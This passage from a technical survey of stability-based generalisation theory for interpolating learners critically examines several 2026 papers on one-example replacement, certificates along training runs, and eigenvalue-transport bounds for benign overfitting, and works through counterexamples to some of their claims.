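2. After one replacement, $f(x)$ changes by at most $\epsilon$ at a fresh input, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
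3. $W_k$ is nearly of rank one, in the sense that its Frobenius norm is at most $1+a\epsilon$ times its largest singular value.

The sample must also be large enough for $\epsilon$ to be small compared with the values of $f$ on the training data.

The proof is easiest to follow when $W_k$ has rank exactly one, because it then passes on only the number $f(x)$. Multiplying the input of a ReLU layer without biases by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The layers after $k$ therefore multiply $f(x)$ by a constant, which is $C_+$ if $f(x)$ is positive and $C_-$ if it is negative. Differences between the later weights of two trained networks can change only these two constants.

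A minimum-norm network spreads its norm equally over its layers, so every weight matrix has norm at most $B$. Layers $k$ to $L$ can then magnify $f$ by at most $B^{L-k+1}$. Since the output at a training example is $\pm1$, $|f(X_j)|$ must be at least $B^{-(L-k+1)}$. Now take a training example $X_j$ that both samples contain, on the same side as the test input. The constant is $C=Y_j/f(X_j)$ for one network and $C'=Y_j/f'(X_j)$ for the other. If $f$ and $f'$ differ by at most $\epsilon$ there,

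$$|C-C'|=\frac{|f(X_j)-f'(X_j)|}{|f(X_j)f'(X_j)|}\le B^{2(L-k+1)}\epsilon.$$

At the test input, $|f'(x)|$ is at most $B^{k-1}$, so the outputs differ by at most

$$|C|\,|f(x)-f'(x)|+|f'(x)|\,|C-C'|\le\big(B^{L-k+1}+B^{2L-k+1}\big)\epsilon.$$

The paper's constants allow for a matrix that is only nearly rank one, and with them the factor for five layers, $k=2$ and $B=2$ is about 4,100 rather than 528.

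Two steps in the proof need repair. The proof uses the stability of $f$ at a training example that the two samples share, but the second condition covers only fresh inputs, so one has to assume stability at both. The third condition is also too weak. El Harzli and colleagues infer from it that the part of $W_k$ outside the leading direction has norm at most $a\epsilon\|W_k\|_F$. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.142 meets the condition with $a\epsilon=0.01$, but that part has 14% of the matrix's norm, well above the inferred limit of 1%. Requiring a ratio of at most $1+(a\epsilon)^2/2$ fixes this and doesn't affect the case of exact rank one.

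### When the low-rank layer is missing

To show that the rank condition matters, El Harzli and colleagues construct a three-layer network with two units per hidden layer. The sample is the input $(1/2,0)$ with label $+1$ and the input $(0,1/10)$ with label $-1$. The minimum-norm network multiplies the coordinates separately, the first by 2 and the second by $-10$. If $(1/4,0)$ with label $+1$ replaces the first example, the multiplier for the first coordinate becomes 4, and the output at $(1/2,0)$ rises from 1 to 2. The leading direction of the middle matrix is the second coordinate in both cases, so $f$ doesn't change.

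This example is valid for samples of two but doesn't extend to large samples. The distribution produces both $(1/4,0)$ and $(1/2,0)$ with label $+1$, and nearly every large sample contains both. A ReLU network without biases cannot fit both exactly, because doubling its input doubles its output. It therefore remains open whether a stable early part and an unstable output can persist as $n$ grows.

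It is also unclear when the theorem's conditions hold together. El Harzli and colleagues assume that the early part is stable. For the rank condition, they cite a theorem guaranteeing that some layer has a ratio of at most $B^{L^*/L}$, where $L^*$ is the depth of a network that can fit the data. With $B=2$ and $L^*=3$, guaranteeing a ratio of 1.01 takes 209 layers, and at that depth the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is at least $2^{211}$. They point out that trained networks develop low-rank layers at much smaller depths, so the guarantee is probably far too pessimistic. For now, though, the rank condition has to be verified by observation.

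El Harzli and colleagues apply the Efron–Stein inequality and find that the variance vanishes only if $\epsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. In the exceptional cases, the output can change by as much as $2B^L$, so this argument also needs $\delta$ to shrink faster than $1/n$. They then insert their result into the high-probability bounds for uniformly stable learners, but those bounds need stability at every test point and for every sample, while their result covers only most fresh inputs.

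They trained eight-layer networks of width 100 to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, and the first five classes from the last five in Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They used weight decay to approximate the minimum norm and stopped once training accuracy passed 99%. The early part of the network was about as stable as the whole, and both became more stable at similar rates as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000 images. The later weight matrices were close to rank one.

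The five networks in each comparison started from the same weights and trained on separate sets of 10,000 images, so the experiment replaced every example rather than just one. The mean squared difference between predictions from two independent samples is twice their variance, which is directly relevant to risk. The experiment gives only a lower bound on the effect of a single replacement, which on average is at least the mean absolute difference between predictions divided by $n$.

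### A certificate along the training run

*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* follows one replacement through training. Two runs share their random choices, and $\Delta_t$ is the distance between their predictors after $t$ steps. Suppose that each step satisfies

$$\Delta_{t+1}\le a_t\Delta_t+b_t.$$

The factor $a_t$ stretches or shrinks the existing difference, and $b_t$ is the new difference that the replaced example introduces. Since $\Delta_0=0$, repeated substitution gives

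$$\Delta_T\le\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}a_k\Big)b_t.$$

The right-hand side is the certificate. Setting $a_t=1$ gives the bound of Hardt and colleagues for smooth convex losses. The new idea is to estimate $a_t$ and $b_t$ from an actual run instead of bounding them in advance.

If the loss at every test point changes by at most $c$ times the distance between two predictors, the expected generalisation gap is at most $c$ times the expected worst-case certificate. The paper proves that this quantity stays large in some cases of benign overfitting by choosing a single input at which replacing one training point changes the loss by a fixed amount. The claim therefore concerns a specially chosen test point, not the parameters themselves or an average over fresh inputs.

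The experiments use linear regression with 256 examples, 512 parameters and label noise of variance 0.0625. The certificate uses the distance between parameter vectors. The paper also reports the root-mean-square difference between the two runs' predictions at independent inputs. The table shows averages over five seeds, and each training error is the test error minus the reported gap.

| Method | Certificate | Training error | Test error |
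|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.000093 | 0.064 | 0.0604 |
| Gradient descent, step 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.065 | 0.0604 |
| Gradient descent, step 0.2 | 0.0224 | 0.065 | 0.0604 |
| Gradient descent, step 0.4 | 0.0448 | 0.064 | 0.0605 |
| Gradient descent, step 0.2, shuffled labels | 0.0185 | 0.064 | 0.0604 |
| Adam | 28.3 | about 0 | 0.2203 |

The paper reports that larger certificates go with larger test errors. In the table, this pattern comes entirely from Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. For gradient descent, the certificate grows eightfold across the step sizes while the test error changes by 0.00001. The certificates are also not quite comparable between methods, because the calculation for Adam sets $a_t=1$ and counts everything else as new difference.

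Only the Adam runs interpolate. The others stop with a training error near the noise variance. Shuffling the labels makes no visible difference to their test error, so they seem to have learned almost nothing from the labels. The shuffled-label runs have a training error of 0.064, which is not an exact fit, although the paper discusses them as a case of interpolation.

For gradient descent with step 0.2, predictions at independent inputs differed by 0.000094, which is 240 times smaller than the certificate. If the replacement is treated as an ordinary fresh draw, $(n/2)\beta_2$ is about 0.000001, as expected for a predictor that has barely moved. The paper's tables do not include this figure for Adam, where it would have been most interesting. Replacing the training input that had the highest leverage, a standard measure of an example's influence on a linear fit, roughly halved both the certificate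 and the difference in predictions, compared with a random replacement.

### A replacement formula for one run

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, write the effect of a replacement as an equation. They consider gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, from fixed starting weights. Let $g_S$ be the vector of derivatives of the training loss with respect to the network's outputs on the sample at the start. The prediction at $x$ after training is then

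$$f_S(x)=f_0(x)-G_S(x)\,g_S,$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network and $G_S(x)$ adds up, over the whole run, how strongly each training output pulls on the prediction at $x$. It uses the neural tangent kernel at every moment of training, so it remains exact when the kernel changes. Writing the same equation for $S^{(i)}$ and subtracting gives

$$f_S(x)-f_{S^{(i)}}(x)=-G_{S,i}(x)\,\delta_i-\big(G_S(x)-G_{S^{(i)}}(x)\big)g_{S^{(i)}}.$$

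Here $G_{S,i}(x)$ is the part of $G_S(x)$ that belongs to example $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the old and new examples' initial derivatives, divided by $n$. The first term is the direct effect of the replaced example. The second term arises because the replacement also changes how all the other examples affect the prediction.

For a linear model with squared loss, changing only a label leaves $G_S$ unchanged, so the direct effect is the only effect. In a deep network, even a label change alters the path the weights take during training. Calculating the second term then requires $G_{S^{(i)}}$, and therefore the second training run one hoped to avoid. The lemma does not imply that this term is generally small. Litman and Guo say that the lemma makes stability bounds computable for a particular run, but none of their figures or tables evaluates it. Their experiments test other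 parts of the theory and a modified version of Adam.

Their explanation of benign overfitting relies on a "reservoir", the directions in the space of training outputs along which training never reduces the loss. They prove that errors in these directions cannot affect any test prediction. But under squared loss, the error along such a direction also never changes during training, so if the network ends with an exact fit, no label noise can have been in the reservoir. Fitted noise is harmless only if its effect on test predictions is small, which depends on $G_S$.

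A further argument, that stochastic gradient descent suppresses noise it could otherwise fit, relies on the assumption that replacing two examples changes the gradient at one of them by only order $1/n$, at least in the directions that carry noise. This is a kind of training-point stability. Once a network fits a noisy label exactly, the gradient at that example is zero, while a network trained without the example still has an error to correct there. The assumption can then hold only in directions where the gradients at fresh examples are also nearly zero.

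Litman and Guo also restate the replacement identity for networks and propose estimating the gap from one run. They calculate how fast the loss at each training example would rise if that example's weight in the training loss were reduced slightly, and average the results. With squared loss, this estimate is zero for every interpolating network, although the true gap equals the risk, because the loss at each training example is already at its minimum. Adding higher-order terms does not always correct the estimate. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, gradient descent from zero reaches the same minimum-norm solution for any positive weights, so changing an example's weight has no effect unless the weight becomes zero.

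## One-point replacement in a spectral and transport framework, 2026

Replacing one example can move an interpolating learner's parameters a long way while hardly changing its predictions at fresh inputs. A preprint from April 2026 combined both changes in a single number and used it to bound the excess risk. The preprint has since been rewritten as *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026), which no longer deals with replacement. The main theorem of version 1 is false, but it is worth working through because, if it were true, fitting noisy labels exactly would be harmless far more often than it is.

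### Movement in a weighted norm

The setting is again a predictor that returns $\langle w,\varphi(x)\rangle$ at input $x$. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of second moments of the features, with eigenvalues $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$, and let $\tau$ be a positive number. Version 1 measures a change $u$ in the parameters by

$$\|u\|_\tau^2=\langle u,(\Sigma+\tau I)u\rangle=\mathbb{E}\langle u,\varphi(X)\rangle^2+\tau\|u\|^2.$$

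The first term on the right is the mean squared change in the prediction at a fresh input. The second is the squared movement of the parameters, multiplied by $\tau$. Of all the parameter vectors that fit the sample exactly, the learner returns the one with the smallest norm of this kind, $\hat w$. If $\hat w^{(i)}$ is the vector it returns after one replacement, the central quantity is

$$T_n(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w-\hat w^{(i)}\|_\tau^2.$$

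For a learner that does not depend on $\tau$, this equals $\beta_2+\tau M$, where $M$ is the mean squared movement of the parameters. In version 1, "transport" means only this movement, measured in a weighted norm, and involves no coupling or Wasserstein distance.

Two further quantities describe the problem. The effective dimension,

$$N(\tau)=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\tau},$$

roughly counts the directions in which the features have variance above $\tau$. The noise alignment $A(\tau)$ is large if the label noise is concentrated on inputs that point in low-variance directions. If the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every input, $A(\tau)$ is simply $\sigma^2$.

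The theorem bounds the expected excess risk by

$$2R^2\tau^{2r}+6\,T_n(\tau)+\frac{6\,N(\tau)\,(1+A(\tau))}{n}.$$

Here $R$ and $r$ describe the target function. The first term is small if the target lies mostly in high-variance directions, and it vanishes if the target is zero.

Remarkably, the coefficient of $T_n(\tau)$ is 6 for every sample size. The Efron–Stein inequality multiplies $\beta_2$ by $n/2$, so its bound tends to zero only if $\beta_2$ shrinks faster than $1/n$. Under version 1's theorem, it would be enough for $T_n(\tau)$ to tend to zero at any rate. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a reason to doubt this, although it isn't a linear model. With noisy labels, its $\beta_2$ tends to zero but its excess risk does not.

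### A test on the sphere

The model of pure noise on a sphere allows an exact test, with dimension $d=2n$, target zero and noise variance 1. All eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ equal $1/d$, so weighting the norm only multiplies it by a constant, and the learner is the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator for every $\tau$. The model's formulas give an excess risk of exactly 1 and a mean squared parameter movement of $8-4/n$.

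Write $t=\tau+1/(2n)$. Then $T_n(\tau)=(8-4/n)\,t$, which is less than $8t$. The effective dimension is $1/t$ and the noise alignment is 1. The first term of the theorem's bound is zero, so the whole bound is at most

$$48\,t+\frac{12}{nt}.$$

At $t=1/(2\sqrt n)$ this equals $48/\sqrt n$. The table shows the two terms for 10,000 examples.

| $\tau$ | Replacement term, $6T_n$ | Effective-dimension term | Bound | True excess risk |
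|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0024 | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.050 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 0.00495 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.40 | 0.024 | 2.43 | 1 |

The theorem therefore fails as stated. Its bound on the excess risk is 0.48 with 10,000 examples and 0.048 with a million, but the true value is 1 in both cases. Larger constants would not fix this, because the bound would still tend to zero as the number of examples grows, while the excess risk does not.

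If feature vectors have length at most $\kappa$, the effective dimension is at most $\kappa^2/\tau$. With constant noise variance and $\tau=1/\sqrt n$, the last term is then of order $1/\sqrt n$ in every such problem, not just on the sphere, however much harm the noise does. The other two terms would have to account for that harm, and on the sphere neither does.

### Where the proof breaks

The proof compares $\hat w$ with what version 1 calls a ghost average. This is the vector $\bar w$ obtained by replacing one training example with a fresh one, averaging over the fresh example, and then averaging over which of the $n$ examples was replaced. Jensen's inequality gives

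$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w-\bar w\|_\tau^2\le T_n(\tau),$$

and this step is correct. The next step is to show that $\bar w$ is close to a fixed vector that does not depend on the sample. Version 1 states that the same replacement argument bounds the sampling fluctuations of $\bar w$ by a constant multiple of $T_n(\tau)$, but it gives no proof of this.

A much simpler learner, which returns the mean of $n$ labels, shows what goes wrong. The labels have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Replacing the $i$-th label and averaging over its replacement removes $Y_i/n$ from the mean. Averaging over $i$ then gives a ghost average of $1-1/n$ times the original mean. With 100 labels, each replacement leaves 99 unchanged, so the ghost average is still 99% of the original mean. Its variance is therefore almost $\sigma^2/n$, the variance of the original mean, while the mean squared effect of one replacement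 is only $2\sigma^2/n^2$.

The same thing happens on the sphere, where the fixed vector is zero. With 10,000 examples and $t=0.005$, the mean of $\|\hat w\|_\tau^2$ is 100. Since $T_n(\tau)$ is 0.04, $\bar w$ must be close to $\hat w$, and the mean of $\|\bar w\|_\tau^2$ is at least 96. The bound in the proof is 0.08 plus a constant multiple of 0.04.

The noise term in the proof has a second problem. For the part of $\bar w$ that comes from label noise, the proof arrives at an expression of order

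$$\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}\big(C(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\big),$$

where $C$ is the second-moment matrix of the features weighted by the squared noise. This is the right answer for a different learner, one that returns $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\frac1n\sum_jY_j\varphi(X_j)$. That learner shrinks its predictions as a penalty would, and it does not fit the labels. On the sphere with $t=0.005$, each label contributes only 2% of itself to the prediction at its own input. An interpolating learner has to reproduce the whole label, so it takes in far more noise.

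Version 1 treats $\tau$ as a scale chosen for the analysis, at which the usual bias-variance tradeoff holds even if the learner has no penalty. But a penalty reduces variance by changing what the learner returns, and $\tau$ cannot do this because it appears only in the analysis.

The Efron–Stein inequality supplies the missing factor. Applied to each coordinate of $\hat w$, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w-\mathbb{E}\hat w\|_\tau^2\le\frac n2\,T_n(\tau).$$

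For a learner that does not depend on $\tau$, the right-hand side of the bound is smallest at $\tau=0$, where it equals $(n/2)\beta_2$. On the sphere with $d=2n$, this value is $2-1/n$, twice the true excess risk. The effective dimension is no longer needed to bound the variance.

Effective dimension can bound the effect of a replacement if it is computed with the penalty that the learner uses. In penalised least squares, the prediction at training input $i$ is a weighted sum of the labels, and the weight $h_i$ on its own label lies between 0 and 1. If the noise variance is 1, replacing only the label $Y_i$ with an independent copy changes this prediction by $2h_i^2$ in mean square. The weights $h_1,\dots,h_n$ add up to the effective dimension at the learner's penalty, so the average change is at most twice the effective dimension divided by $n$. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares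 via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) proves a bound of this form, with 4 in place of 2, for Gaussian noise and fixed inputs, in a setting that includes models that are linear in their parameters.

If the effective dimension is 100 and there are 10,000 examples, the average change is at most 0.04. As the penalty tends to zero and the learner approaches an exact fit, every $h_i$ tends to 1 and the effective dimension rises to $n$. The bound in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* is then 4 and the true change is 2, so any correct bound at the training inputs must be at least 2 in this limit.

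### Repairing one fit and breaking the others

A separate proposition in version 1, meant to show that $T_n(\tau)$ is small, also fails. On the sphere with 100 examples in 200 dimensions and $\tau=1$, it gives an upper bound of 0.16 on $T_n$, but the true value is about 8.

The proof adds a "repair vector" to the old solution so that it fits the new example. But this vector also changes the predictions at the other training inputs, so the result no longer fits those examples. In the earlier case with two features in the plane, $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(0.8,0.6)$ with label 0, the shortest step from $(1,0)$ that fits the second example ends at $(0.36,-0.48)$, a squared distance of 0.64. The prediction at the first input is then 0.36 instead of 1, and fitting both examples requires a squared distance of 1.78. For the nearly parallel pair of features, the two squared distances are about 1 and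 99.

One can see without any formula for the sphere that 0.16 is too small. The mean squared change in an interpolating learner's prediction at the replaced input equals its expected risk. A lemma in version 1 shows that $\langle\varphi,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\varphi\rangle$ is at most $\kappa^2/\tau$ for every feature vector, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a change $u$ in the parameters changes any prediction by at most $\|u\|_\tau\,\kappa/\sqrt\tau$. Together these give

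$$T_n(\tau)\ge\frac{\tau}{\kappa^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S)).$$

In the example, the risk is 2, so $T_n(1)$ is at least 2. With noisy labels, $T_n(\tau)$ cannot tend to zero for any fixed $\tau$.

Version 1 also assumes, for part of its theory, that the terms of its bound limit the excess risk from below as well as from above. Under that assumption, it calls their combination, the Fredriksson index, "the correct asymptotic yardstick". An appendix supports the assumption by estimating that exact fits to pure noise make a contribution of order $\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}(C(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1})$. On the sphere with 10,000 examples and $t=0.005$, this is 0.02, a fiftieth of the true excess risk. A lower bound of that size may well be valid, but it is much too low to indicate how large the excess risk is.

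### Transport of eigenvalues

In the rewritten version, which has three authors where version 1 had one, Imanov and colleagues instead ask which changes to the covariance of the features preserve benign overfitting. In practice, this covariance is never known exactly, and it changes while a network learns its features. "Transport" now has its usual mathematical meaning, but it applies to the eigenvalues of the population covariance, and the training sample no longer changes.

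They use a standard approximation to the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. Let $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance, and choose a threshold $\kappa$ (no longer a bound on the length of feature vectors) such that

$$\sum_i s_i=n,\qquad s_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

The number $s_i$ is the share of the signal in direction $i$ that the learner recovers on average. It is close to 1 for eigenvalues far above $\kappa$ and close to 0 for those far below. Label noise then contributes approximately

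$$\sigma^2\,\frac{v}{1-v},\qquad v=\frac1n\sum_is_i^2$$

to the excess risk. Fitting noise is benign if $v$ tends to 0, tempered if it tends to a limit between 0 and 1, and catastrophic if it tends to 1. When at most half of the sample size's worth of eigenvalues lie above $\kappa$, $v$ agrees up to constant factors with the effective-rank expression of Bartlett and colleagues.

If all $d$ eigenvalues are equal, every $s_i$ equals $n/d$, and so does $v$. For $d=2n$, the noise contribution is therefore $\sigma^2$, which is the correct value on the sphere. Version 1's theorem allowed no more than 0.48 there with 10,000 examples.

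Each $s_i$ depends only on the difference between $\ln\lambda_i$ and $\ln\kappa$. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same factor multiplies $\kappa$ by that factor too and leaves $v$ unchanged. This makes the logarithms of the eigenvalues the natural coordinates. Suppose $\ln\lambda_j$ increases slightly. The threshold has to rise so that the shares still add up to $n$, and the combined effect on $v$ is

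$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial\ln\lambda_j}=\frac2n\,s_j(1-s_j)(s_j-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is an average of the shares with weights proportional to $s_i(1-s_i)$. The factor $s_j(1-s_j)$ makes the influence of an eigenvalue fade with its distance from the threshold. An eigenvalue a thousand times larger or smaller than $\kappa$ has an influence of at most $0.002/n$.

Since $\bar s$ lies between 0 and 1, the derivative is at most $8/(27n)$ in absolute value, the limit being approached at $s_j=2/3$ and $\bar s=0$, or at $s_j=1/3$ and $\bar s=1$. Now move all the log-eigenvalues of one covariance in straight lines to those of another, matching them in order of size. Adding up the effects gives

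$$|v-v'|\le\frac{8}{27n}\,\overline W_1,$$

where $\overline W_1$ is the total distance that the log-eigenvalues travel. This is a Wasserstein distance without the usual division by the number of points, and one may first shift all the log-eigenvalues by a common amount to make it smaller. If 100 eigenvalues each change by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, the total distance is at most 100. With 10,000 examples, $v$ then changes by at most 0.003, whatever the number of dimensions. Imanov and colleagues show that no constant below 8/27 would do.

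### Changes that matter and changes that don't

A few directions can change by any amount without much effect. Suppose $\Sigma'$ differs from $\Sigma$ by a matrix of rank $k$, and both have rank above $n$. By Weyl's inequalities, the number of eigenvalues above any given level then changes by at most $k$. With the threshold held fixed, the sum of the $s_i$ and the sum of the $s_i^2$ each change by at most $k$. The threshold must then move until the $s_i$ add up to $n$ again, which changes their sum by at most $k$ once more. While it moves, the sum of squares changes at most twice as fast as the sum itself. The total change in the sum of squares is at most $3k$, and hence

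$$|v-v'|\le\frac{3k}{n}.$$

For example, with 200 examples and 4,000 equal eigenvalues, $v$ is 0.05. If 20 of the eigenvalues become extremely large, their shares rise to nearly 1 and the other 3,980 divide the remaining total of 180. This raises $v$ to 0.14, while the bound of $3k/n$ allows a change of 0.3. In simulations with up to 80 enlarged eigenvalues, the change in $v$ likewise depended on their number and hardly at all on their size, which went up to a million. The bound is at most three times too large in the worst case.

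However, a change to the covariance that looks tiny can end benign overfitting. If one eigenvalue is 1 and $n^2$ others are $1/n^2$ each, the noise spreads over the many weak directions and does little harm. Raising $n$ of the weak eigenvalues to $1/n$ ends the benign overfitting. For 100 examples, this raises 100 of the 10,000 weak eigenvalues from 0.0001 to 0.01. The largest change to an eigenvalue is 0.0099, compared with a largest eigenvalue of 1, and the two covariances differ by about 10% in the Frobenius norm. Both differences tend to zero as $n$ grows.

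The noise contribution nevertheless rises from about $0.02\sigma^2$ to $0.19\sigma^2$. As $n$ grows, it tends to zero for the original covariance and to about $0.17\sigma^2$ for the changed one. The raised eigenvalues are close to the threshold, so the learner recovers about 38% of both the signal and the noise in each of those directions. The difference does appear in the log-eigenvalues. Each of the 100 increases by $\ln100$, or 4.6, for a total of 460, and the transport bound then allows any change in $v$.

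An intermediate version of the preprint measured the distance between the eigenvalues instead of their logarithms. In this example that distance tends to zero, so a bound based on it could guarantee benign overfitting only for changes small enough relative to the weak eigenvalues. The intermediate version also assumed that the two covariances have the same eigenvectors, but in its own experiment, rotating the eigenvectors while keeping all the eigenvalues fixed left the distance at zero and changed the excess risk by up to 0.009 from a base of 0.161. The rewritten version does not need this assumption, because $v$ does not depend on the eigenvectors and a separate bound for the bias accounts for how much of the signal lies in each direction.

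That second bound is necessary because $v$ can be small even when the learner misses the signal, as it did almost entirely on the sphere in 10,000 dimensions. Imanov and colleagues show that the bias changes little if little of the signal's variance crosses the threshold, and they combine the two results to bound the change in the full risk. They also give a cruder bound for large numbers of dimensions. If every eigenvalue changes by at most 10% in either direction, $v$ changes by at most a factor of $1.1^4$, or about 1.46.

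None of these bounds limits the effect of replacing a training example. The $3k/n$ bound does not apply to the sample covariance, even though one replacement changes that matrix by at most rank 2, because the bound requires a rank above $n$ and the covariance of $n$ examples has rank at most $n$. The bound also compares the average risks of two learning problems. Two samples from the same problem have the same population covariance, so $v$ is identical for both, even if the two learned predictors behave very differently.

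### Simulations, learned features and images

The theorems are exact statements about the approximate risk formula, so their usefulness depends on that formula's accuracy. The formula is very accurate for Gaussian features. With 150 examples, about 3,000 dimensions and eigenvalues proportional to $1/i$, it gave an excess risk of 0.084, and the simulated value was 0.086. In further tests, some with random signs in place of Gaussian variables and some with a penalty, the largest relative error was 4.2%.

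In a more demanding experiment, Imanov and colleagues used learned features. They took one large gradient step on the first layer of a network with 1,024 hidden units, then used the hidden units as features to fit pure noise on 256 fresh examples. They compared the simulated $v$ with the formula.

| Step size (relative) | Largest eigenvalue | Bound on the change in $v$ | $v$ from the formula | $v$ in simulation |
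|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 122.7 | 0.165 | 0.517 | 0.523 |
| 4 | 446.7 | 0.540 | 0.502 | 0.536 |
| 8 | 614.9 | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.652 |

The paper reports that $v$ moved by less than 0.04 although the largest eigenvalue grew more than a hundredfold. This is true of the formula, but in the simulation $v$ rose by 0.128 at the largest step. The noise contribution therefore rose from $1.10\sigma^2$ to $1.87\sigma^2$, while the formula predicted a slight fall. The transport bound held, but at the two largest steps it only limited the change in $v$ to 0.54 or more. A larger change was already impossible, because $v$ starts near 0.53 and always lies between 0 and 1.

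The last experiment used random features of 1,797 small images of digits, with 300 images for training, and rescaled the variance of chosen groups of directions. The formula worked for most of these changes but failed for one. Two ways of computing the solution agreed to ten digits, so rounding error did not cause the failure. Imanov and colleagues conclude that no theory based only on the spectrum could predict this case. The eigenvalues give the variance of the features in each direction, but two sets of features can have the same variances and very different distributions. For instance, the values along one direction may be nearly zero for most images and very large for a few, so what the learner does with that direction depends on whether those few are in the training sample.
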